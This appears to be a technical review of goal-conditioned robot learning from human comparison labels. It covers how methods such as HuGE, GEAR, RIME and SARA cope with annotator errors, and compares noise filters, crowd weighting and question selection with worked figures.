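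The proof also allows for an imperfectly trained policy, but small errors can add up over an episode. If the policy is within ε of the ideal one in every situation, its chance of success falls by less than εT, where T is the length of an episode. In the four rooms, where episodes last 50 steps, an error of 1% could lower the chance of success by up to 50 percentage points.

For unpredictable environments, Ghosh and colleagues have only a looser bound, which subtracts 4T(T − 1)v² from the training objective. Here T is the number of steps and v is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With 50 steps and a difference of 1%, the bound subtracts 0.98, almost the full range of a probability.

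HuGE departs from this theory in one way that the proof doesn't cover. Its policy doesn't take the number of remaining steps as an input, so a move that led straight to the goal and a move that led there after a long detour become examples for the same situation, and the policy learns a mixture of the two.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in some environments the method never finds the best policy. It can also produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and repeated rounds can make it worse still. In their example with two equally common tasks, one round lowered the return by about 13%. Larger networks and more data don't help, because the method fails by mixing experience from different tasks.

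Mixing tasks does harm when the agent passes through the same place on the way to different goals and should act differently there. It does no harm if the tasks take place in separate states, and it can help if they need similar actions. In the four rooms, every route out of the starting room begins at the same doorway, so practice for one goal often helps with another. On the nine-room floor, the agent starts in the middle room and may have to leave it in different directions, so the risk of harm should be greater.

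*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods of this family come close to the best policy if the environment is close enough to a predictable one. In other environments, a tiny change to the environment can change performance abruptly. The results for repeated training need extra conditions unless the policy always includes some random actions. The paper also assumes a finite number of states and leaves out errors from neural networks and limited data.

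Other training methods may make better use of the same records. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, did better than imitation on relabelled data. Adding imitation to Q-learning helped only for actions that, according to those value estimates, brought the agent closer to its goal. However, *How Far I'll Go* (2022) concludes that value-based relabelling isn't optimal for most choices of reward function.

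With imitation, an agent also misses what it could learn from its failures. An agent that hits the wall on its way to the top right room doesn't learn that going up failed to reach the room. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) treats this as the central limitation of the method and adds negative feedback for missing the original goal.

HuGE has therefore been proved to still converge on the best policy only in a simplified version and in a predictable world. The simulated tasks are probably close to that predictable. A robot whose gripper slips or whose wheels skid is less predictable, so the labels might affect its final policy as well as how fast it learns.

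### What "eventually" costs

Under the selection formula, every visited state keeps some chance of selection, but that chance can be too small to matter. HuGE's settings list a rollout buffer of 1,000. If this means the program keeps only the latest 1,000 episodes, a state the agent has reached only once can be picked only until its episode drops out. With a chance of one in 163,000 per pick, the program would pick it within 1,000 tries only 0.6% of the time.

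GEAR doesn't meet this premise, because its test can rule out a visited state completely. It may be unable to select a newly discovered state beyond a doorway until the robot has gone through the doorway several more times, by luck or while heading somewhere else.

A state that the program picks may still be hard to reach again, because the policy has been trained on only one example of how to get there. If the agent gets stuck on the way, it starts its random moves from where it is, so it still collects data, but not from the chosen state.

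The robot that drew a U shows how much time the right choice of state can save. It had five possible actions and 12 steps per attempt, and Torne and colleagues say that only the exact right actions produced a clean letter. There are 5¹² (about 244 million) possible sequences, so at one random attempt a minute, the robot would need about 460 years on average to find the right one.

Now suppose the robot can return reliably to any partial drawing and then makes one random move. If the goal selector always picks the best partial drawing, each new stroke takes five attempts on average, and the whole letter takes 60. If wrong labels reduce the chance of picking the right drawing to one in 1,000, the robot needs 60,000 attempts, or six weeks without a break at one a minute. Learning still succeeds eventually, but few laboratories would wait that long. (The real robot had a head start from five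 demonstrations.)

The time needed to explore also rises steeply with the number of objects. Five objects in a kitchen, each with ten possible positions, can be arranged in 100,000 ways. A program without useful labels treats all these arrangements alike, so even after the robot has seen the one it needs to explore from, it may not return to it for a very long time.

### Recognising success

Relabelling needs a rule for deciding which goal a state achieves, even though it is often described as needing no reward. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that the standard form assumes a function that maps each state to a single achieved goal. HuGE avoids this by treating each state as its own goal, so no person has to confirm that the agent reached it.

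Torne and colleagues assume that the program can sample examples of the goal, so someone must still supply coordinates or a picture of the finished task. This is easy when the goal is a position on a floor plan, but harder when it is "a drawing that people would accept as a U", which covers many different pictures.

HuGE is therefore robust to wrong comparisons from annotators, but not to a wrong goal from the designer. If the goal image shows a hand that only seems to hold an object, an image-based policy may learn to reproduce that appearance, even if the comparisons are accurate. The robot's records can't correct this, because real and fake grasps look the same in them too.

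GEAR has to detect success during training as well, because the robot turns back only after it reaches its goal. For the real wheeled robot, the program used a stopping threshold of 0.1 on the distance to the goal.

### Wrong answers in the four rooms

Torne and colleagues ran their noise test in the four rooms at levels of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If these levels are standard deviations and the noise on each state is independent, the near-tie formula converts them into error rates.

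| Noise | Two states 0.1 apart in distance | Neighbouring rooms (0.5) | Start and goal (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 8% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 13% |

The agent learned to reach the goal at every level of noise, although it took longer as the noise increased. At the highest level, the goal selector rated three places as close to the goal, only one of which was the goal itself. The agent explored from all three and learned to reach each one. Torne and colleagues say that an agent maximising the goal selector's ratings as a reward could have settled at one of the two wrong places.

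This is good evidence that HuGE tolerates near-tie errors in a small maze. The 36% error rate between neighbouring rooms is well above the 5% to 15% that seems plausible for people comparing clear pictures. But the four-room maze is easy to solve without good guidance. Exploration without any human guidance ended only 0.13 units from the goal, so even useless labels wouldn't have kept the agent away for long. A harder test would add the same noise to a task where unguided exploration fails, such as stacking blocks.

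The noise was also independent, so it didn't test the effect of shared mistakes. The closest test of that is in Torne's thesis. Torne and colleagues trained a goal selector on labels that deliberately pointed to the room before the final one, and the agent still learned to reach the final room when told to go there. However, the earlier room is on the correct route, so the false labels led the agent most of the way. Labels that favoured the top wall of the starting room would have been a much harder test.

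Torne and colleagues also stopped training the goal selector at different points, when the agent entered the first, second, third or final room. The agent succeeded in every case, but took longer when the selector's training stopped earlier. The chart for this test runs to 700,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the noise test, so missing labels seem to have slowed learning more than noisy ones did. A frozen selector still gives some guidance, because its estimates extend beyond the states that annotators compared.

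That ability to generalise also saves labels compared with sending the agent straight to the states the annotator picked, as in dynamical distance learning. The trained selector needed 40% fewer labels with queries every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer with queries every 500. The direct version failed in two of four runs at 100 episodes and three of four at 500, so the 59% figure probably depends on a single successful run. These failures are stronger evidence for the trained selector than the percentages are.

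### Is noise the reason learned rewards failed?

Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with an agent that maximised a reward learned from comparisons. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs, on a scale that differs between tasks. Bandu is a game of building a tower from odd-shaped blocks. The last column shows PPO with the simulated annotator's own score as its reward.

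| Task | HuGE | Learned reward | PPO with the annotator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did far better than the learned reward on most tasks, but wrong labels can't be the reason, because the simulated labels had no added noise, according to the thesis. In block stacking and Bandu, the agent failed even when it received the annotator's score directly, so better labels couldn't have helped much. It failed on those tasks because the score was untuned and the algorithm couldn't learn from it.

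The four rooms and the maze are more informative, because PPO succeeded with the exact score and failed with the reward learned from comparisons. Something went wrong in learning the reward, even though the labels were clean. The reward kept changing as new labels arrived, and training may not have spaced the states' rewards correctly. The learned-reward agent also used a much smaller policy network than the exact-score agent, and its reward model didn't take the goal as an input.

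Torne and colleagues repeated the comparison in the four rooms with 660 labels from two people. HuGE learned the task, while the learned reward failed with the same number of labels. But the learned reward had also failed with clean labels, so this doesn't show that human error made the difference. An experiment to isolate the effect of wrong answers would need two methods that both succeed on clean labels, with the same errors then added to each.

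### People and real robots

HuGE's largest test with people was in a simulated kitchen, where 2,678 labels from 109 volunteers worked better than 1,670 from four annotators (six annotators and 1,600 labels in the thesis). In each case the agent also started from five demonstrations. The demonstrations alone weren't enough, since an agent that only imitated them ended 11.4 units from the goal, about as far as one that used relabelling without guidance.

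Between 70 and 80 of the volunteers had a college or graduate degree; the exact number is unclear because some people ticked more than one level of education. Judging whether a microwave is open doesn't require a degree, but the volunteers were also acquaintances of the team, who may be more careful than strangers. MIT's account links the 109 volunteers to the real robot, but according to the paper they labelled only the simulated kitchen.

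Torne and colleagues trained the real robot on small camera images, with 130 to 150 labels and five imperfect demonstrations per task. The experiments show that the method can work on a real robot in a practical amount of time. They don't show how much the labels contributed or how many wrong labels the robot could have tolerated, because there was no comparison without labels or with deliberately wrong ones.

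GEAR provides better evidence about using answers from strangers, though only those with good records on earlier jobs. Balsells and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to cross a furnished living room with 453 labels from 40 paid web workers, and a robot arm to push an object across a table with 200 labels from 22 workers in an hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations, and its success rate rose during training. The arm still needed someone to nudge the object out of a corner about every half hour.

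When GEAR learned from four different sources of labels in the simulated four rooms, the number of labels ranged from 327 to 752 with no obvious effect on the result. This suggests that the task needs few labels, which makes it a poor test of label quality. If a few hundred labels are more than enough, one group could make many more mistakes than another and still train an equally good agent.

### Later methods

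No independent group seems to have repeated the HuGE or GEAR experiments, but several later methods also use people to guide exploration. *MENTOR* (2024) splits the agent into a high-level policy, which picks intermediate goals, and low-level policies, which try to reach them. One low-level policy explores while another learns from its experience. People compare intermediate goals, and their answers train a reward model for the high-level policy, so wrong answers could teach the agent to pick bad intermediate goals. This is closer to the usual problem with learned rewards than anything in HuGE is.

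*CueLearner* (2025) asks people for relative feedback, which indicates how the agent could improve an action. The agent can also receive a reward from its environment, so human advice doesn't have to define the task. This reward can correct bad advice, but someone has to build it.

*Goal-Reaching Policy Learning from Non-Expert Observations via Effective Subgoal Guidance* (2024) replaces the comparisons with recordings of non-experts. Its method uses the recordings to learn which states are worth exploring and which intermediate goals to aim for, and the robot then practises reaching those goals itself. The guidance depends on what the recordings cover, and a detour that everyone in them takes could mislead the robot much as a shared mistake in the labels would.

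## Ways to limit the damage

A wrong answer can do less damage when a project uses labels only to choose where to explore. Projects can also prevent some wrong answers, outvote them with other annotators' answers, or remove them before training. Random slips are the easiest errors to deal with, and mistakes that most annotators share are the hardest because there is no disagreement in the labels to reveal them.

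### Control questions

Balsells and colleagues allowed one error on the four control questions in each set of 12. That rule accepts 31% of workers who click at random and rejects 5% of careful workers who answer 10% of questions wrongly. Using eight control questions and allowing two errors would lower those figures to 14% and 4%. But each set would then yield four useful answers instead of eight, so each would cost twice as much.

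Easy control questions detect random clicking and misread instructions. They detect a worker who ignores the couch in the living room only if one of the questions has the couch in the way, so whoever writes the questions has to suspect that mistake in advance. Even three such trap questions are informative. An annotator who errs at random on 10% of pairs gets all three wrong once in 1,000 times. One who judges by straight-line distance errs on 92% of such pairs and gets all three wrong 78% of the time. If most workers fail the trap questions, the problem is in the picture or the instructions.

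A worker who fails may still be useful. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, use expert-labelled items to find annotators who are consistently wrong, and then reverse their answers. That would rescue the labels of a GEAR worker who kept choosing the state closer to the old target. Each annotator gets a score

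α = (p − q)(1 − E)

where p is the share of expert-labelled items they got right, q is 1 − p, and E is the entropy H(p), which is highest for a pure guesser. The score is 0.42 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.006 at 60% and −0.42 at 10%, and a negative score reverses the answer.

In tests on classification tasks, mostly with simulated labels, this method still worked with a larger share of bad annotators than majority voting could handle. However, the formula that turns α into a voting weight, as printed, never gives a weight below 0.5, and it gives an annotator who is right 90% of the time only 0.78 on an item of average difficulty. Annotators who guess therefore have more influence than they should.

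### Letting people decline

A person who can't tell which state is closer has to guess if the program requires an answer. An "I don't know" button removes those guesses, but it may also remove some correct answers. In the four rooms, HuGE measured the effect of losing correct answers by using a simulated annotator that skipped close pairs. When the annotator skipped every pair whose distances to the goal differed by less than 0.5, the agent still learned to reach the goal, but clearly more slowly. The test doesn't show the benefit of the button, because the simulated annotator would have answered the close pairs correctly.

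Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied an "About Equal" button for comparisons of robot movements. Their model adds a smallest noticeable difference δ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(better one) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

P(worse one) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap))

The remaining probability goes to the "About Equal" button. With a gap of 1 and no button, people pick the worse option 27% of the time. With the same gap, the button and δ = 1, they pick the worse option 12% of the time, pick the better one 50% of the time and press the button 38% of the time. The program also learns from these presses, since people press the button more often when the gap is small.

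In simulations, the button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, but this was partly because the simulated users followed the same formula. Neither button helps with confident mistakes, because an annotator who hasn't noticed that the couch matters has no reason to press one.

### Informative pairs that people can answer

A program can learn more from each answer by choosing its questions, but choosing them carelessly leads to the pairs people find hardest to compare. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

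They show that a popular selection method, *volume removal*, has this flaw in an extreme form. The program keeps many candidate reward functions, each with a weight, and looks for the question whose answer should remove the most weight. If it shows the same clip twice, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so any answer halves every weight. The formula scores this as the best possible result, although the candidates' relative weights stay the same and the program learns nothing. In practice the method works because the search usually ends on a different question.

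Bıyık and colleagues recommend maximising *information gain* instead:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

The first term measures how uncertain the program's prediction is, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. If there are two candidates and both predict 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the pair is a tie whichever candidate is right. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits, because the person finds the question easy under either candidate. In the four rooms, an untrained program's predictions might be equally uncertain when comparing two neighbouring spots in the starting room and when comparing the doorway with the top wall, but only the second pair is worth asking about.

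Fifteen people tried the two selection methods on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 tried them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

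The same calculation provides a stopping rule. The program should stop when even the best remaining question would supply too little information to justify the annotator's time. An annotator who is right 60% of the time on a pair supplies only 0.03 bits, so if the minimum is set at 0.1 bits per question, the program shouldn't ask about that pair.

Information gain depends on a model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Their model infers difficulty from the gap in reward, so it would treat the couch pair as easy if the candidates all predicted a clear answer. It also cannot represent a ball that the goal frame hides from the camera.

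### Three answers to one question

If three people answer the same question and each is independently right 72% of the time, the majority is right 81% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) combined three people's comparisons of text summaries this way, but agreement with the researchers' own labels rose from 72% to only 77%.

Shared errors could explain the shortfall. If everyone gives the same wrong answer on 22% of pairs and errs independently 8% of the time on the rest, agreement would be 72% for one person and 77% for three.

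Mistakes in the researchers' labels would have the same effect. The figures also fit if the workers were wrong 13% of the time and the researchers 20%, with all errors independent. It would be odd for the researchers to be less accurate than the workers, so shared errors or pairs without a right answer probably account for part of the gap. Under either explanation, asking more people can't raise agreement much above 80%.

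Even when errors are independent, asking the same question three times is usually a poor use of the answers. The table shows how much information three answers carry, assuming the program starts with no information about which answers are right and the pairs are unrelated.

| Error rate | One answer on each of three pairs | Three answers on one pair | Three answers on one pair, keeping only the majority |
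|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.59 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.82 bits |
| 28% | 0.43 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.30 bits |

With accurate annotators, new pairs provide nearly twice as much information as repeated questions. With poor annotators the advantage is about 20%, or more if the program records only the majority answer and not whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. But repeating a question prevents the network from memorising a single wrong answer if two correct ones outvote it. Repeats also show how often annotators disagree and who disagrees with whom, which researchers need to know before they can give better annotators more weight.

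### Weighting annotators by reliability

A plain majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter. If three annotators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 88% of the time, so it would be better to listen only to the first.

The program can work out who is reliable without knowing any right answers. If errors are independent, the first two annotators agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For the first annotator, with accuracy a,

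(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and a is 90%. But −0.8 is also a solution. Three annotators who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often. To choose between the two solutions, the program has to assume that most people are right.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) apply the same idea to larger groups with an older technique, the Spectral Meta-Learner. It takes the voting weights from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the annotators' answers. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, 100 of each size, comparing clips of a walking robot, with most individual error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the plain majority in about 90% of the crowds and nearly always beat the best individual. Its advantage over the majority was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points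 and was largest when the annotators differed most in accuracy.

In one crowd of 15, where the weighted vote was 4 points more accurate than the majority vote, agents trained on the weighted labels scored higher than those trained on majority labels in all three walking and running tasks. In a crowd where the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, the agents' scores differed less. The method needs everyone to answer every pair, so each of those labels took 15 answers. Collecting one answer on each of 15 pairs instead might have trained the agent better, but Chhan and colleagues didn't test that.

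The weights can also reveal disagreement among annotators. In another simulation, 11 annotators wanted a one-legged robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. Later the robot did both well, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the weights no longer separated them.

This is useful as a warning but dangerous as an automatic correction, because if 11 of 15 annotators ignore the couch, the program would penalize the four who noticed it.

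A program can limit the damage from wrong answers more easily if it has another source of information. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) assumes that the agent already receives a reward from its environment and that people judge single actions as "right" or "wrong". A "right" from a person with reliability C multiplies the odds that the action is best by C / (1 − C). This factor is 9 for a reliability of 0.9, 1.5 for 0.6 and 0.43 for 0.3, so approval from someone who is usually wrong counts against the action. The program alternates between estimating the best actions and estimating each person's reliability, and it uses the rewards it has received in both estimates.

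In a small Pac-Man game, agents that assumed a reliability of 0.8 did badly when the true figure was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that estimated the reliability did well at every level. When the true figure was 0.8, assuming it worked slightly better than estimating it.

Erskine and colleagues then used four simulated annotators with reliabilities from 0.3 to 0.9 and asked only about the actions the program was least sure of. On a simulated diabetes task, this kept an adult patient's blood glucose in the healthy range 89% of the time, against 80% with randomly chosen questions and 61% without feedback. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions this way made almost no difference. The simulated annotators made independent errors. The learning algorithm also stores a separate value for every state and action, which isn't feasible for a robot with a camera.

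### RIME: dropping and reversing suspicious labels

Most projects have only one label per pair, so they can't compare annotators, but they can compare each label with the reward model's prediction based on all the other labels. RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, discards labels that fit the predictions badly and reverses those that fit very badly.

The threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on a correct label is never more than ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so it gives a flipped answer at most 1 − exp(−ρ). With ρ = 0.1, that is 9.5%, which corresponds to a loss of 2.35. Any label with a lower loss can't be a flip. RIME estimates ρ as the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update, and keeps a label if its loss is below

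−ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs

where s is the standard deviation of the losses. The factor β falls from 3 to 1 during training, because early on a correct label may have a high loss simply because the robot has started doing something new. If s is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85, and a label to which the model gives a 5% chance (a loss of 3.0) passes at first but not later. RIME reverses a label when its loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded answer less than one chance in 1,000.

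This kind of filter depends on the accuracy of the reward model's early predictions. RIME builds on PEBBLE, whose reward model starts from random weights when the novelty-seeking exploration phase ends. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at that point, especially with noisy labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty bonus during exploration, a *warm start* that keeps the agent's reward from changing abruptly when the labels arrive.

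The next table compares PEBBLE with RIME when both have the same number of labels (500 for the walker, 2,000 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the button).

| Flips | Walker, return | Four-legged robot, return | Button, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 749 → 909 | 292 → 484 | 93% → 100% |
| 20% | 490 → 806 | 171 → 400 | 22% → 92% |
| 30% | 230 → 493 | 125 → 117 | 18% → 39% |

The gains are largest at a 20% error rate. At 30%, RIME needs more labels, and doubling the number raised its scores to 741, 301 and 80%. Handling errors accounts for only part of the gain, since RIME also beat PEBBLE on the walker with error-free labels (959 against 877). On a running robot, the two methods did equally well on average across the error rates.

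Cheng and colleagues also removed one part of RIME at a time, using the doubled number of labels with 30% of them flipped. On the walker, the warm start alone scored 483 and the filter alone 457, compared with 741 for both and 431 for neither. On the button task, the filter alone reached 65% and the warm start alone only 26%. A much simpler filter, which discards up to 30% of the labels with the highest loss, reached 74%, close to RIME's 80%. That filter had an unfair advantage because its limit happened to match the true error rate.

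RIME also clearly outperformed PEBBLE on the five students' 100 backflip labels. This is encouraging, but it was one task, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement came from the filter or the warm start. With so few labels, the warm start may have mattered more.

RIME can make a shared mistake worse. If most annotators misjudge the couch pair, the reward model learns their answer, and the correct answers from the few who noticed the couch then have high loss.

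### SARA: learning what preferred behaviour has in common

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* introduces SARA, a method that sorts clips into two sets instead of fitting individual pairs. It puts the winning clip of each comparison into a preferred set and the losing clip into a non-preferred set. Tied clips go into both sets. One neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a second network combines the lists from many clips into one.

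In each round of training, the program randomly splits each set in half again, so the networks can't rely on which clips are together. It then adjusts the networks so that their summaries of the two preferred halves are similar to each other and different from those of the non-preferred halves. After training, the program summarises the whole preferred set once, and the agent's reward at each moment is the similarity between its recent behaviour and that summary.

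A flipped label puts two clips into the wrong sets, but each is one of hundreds in its set and has little in common with the others. In a Bradley-Terry model, the same label would have the most influence when the model had ranked the pair correctly.

The method learns from fixed recordings. The table shows average scores over the six tasks used in the earlier test of Preference Transformer and DPPO. The "trimmed" column shows scores with an added filter that discards the labels with the highest loss.

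| Added flips | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer, trimmed | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 | 55 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 | 52 |

SARA's average doesn't change until more than 20% of the labels are flipped. The paper reports that its advantage over each rival is statistically significant across 24 results, but these come from only six tasks, each tested at four error rates, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. SARA's rewards also matched the true reward better. On the walker recordings with expert behaviour, the correlation was 0.81 with 20% of labels flipped, against 0.11 for Preference Transformer. Scores usually fell when the researchers kept a similar network but fitted pairs instead of sets, which suggests that the method's robustness comes from the sets.

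The drawback is that SARA discards the record of which clips were compared with each other. On one hopper task without added flips, it scored 80 while DPPO scored 108, and the paper recommends pairwise models when labels are accurate. Losing the pairs could be a bigger problem for state comparisons. A doorway halfway along the route wins against the starting room and loses to the room beyond, so it would end up in both the preferred and the rejected sets, and its place in the order, which a distance estimate needs, would be lost. SARA would also learn an error that everyone makes, such as wrongly preferring the picture of the robot behind the couch.

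### Filters and errors that aren't random

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to handle labels flipped at random. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested it on errors that depend on what the clips show and concluded that it often fails. The table compares RIME's average returns with PEBBLE's when 20% of the labels were wrong.

| Task | Method | Random flips | Similar clips | Pairs the reward model is least sure of |
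|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 563 | 593 | 628 |
| Walker | RIME | 633 | 658 | 674 |
| Running robot | PEBBLE | 584 | 539 | 488 |
| Running robot | RIME | 555 | 568 | 455 |
| Four-legged robot | PEBBLE | 175 | 160 | 206 |
| Four-legged robot | RIME | 328 | 278 | 340 |

RIME is ahead in seven of the nine comparisons, so at this error rate it still helps on two of the three robots. Li and colleagues compared four methods, and if all four were equally good, each would miss first place in 75% of tests. They emphasise that RIME missed first place in 94% of tests on the running robot, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot, but only the running robot's figure is worse than 75%.

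The failures are clearer at higher error rates. With 30% errors, RIME's return on the four-legged robot fell from 313 with random flips to 130 with a mixture of noise based on joint forces and on the model's uncertainty. With 40% errors, its return on the running robot fell from 309 with random flips to almost zero with a mixture based on similarity and uncertainty.

RIME's threshold explains much of this. On a pair that the model rates 50–50, either answer has a loss of 0.69, far below the threshold of 2.35 in the example above, so RIME keeps every flipped label on such a pair. But errors that follow a visible pattern aren't always harder to remove. Noise based on joint forces alone did less harm than random flips on the walker at every error rate, perhaps because the wrong labels shared a feature that made them easier to detect.

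Li and colleagues also describe TREND (2025), which trains three reward models that select clean-looking labels for one another, so that a single model doesn't keep reinforcing its own mistakes. TREND worked with up to 40% of labels randomly flipped, but it also needed demonstrations. Li and colleagues couldn't test it on the kinds of noise they studied because its code isn't public. The demonstrations may matter as much as the filter, since they provide evidence about the task that doesn't depend on comparisons.
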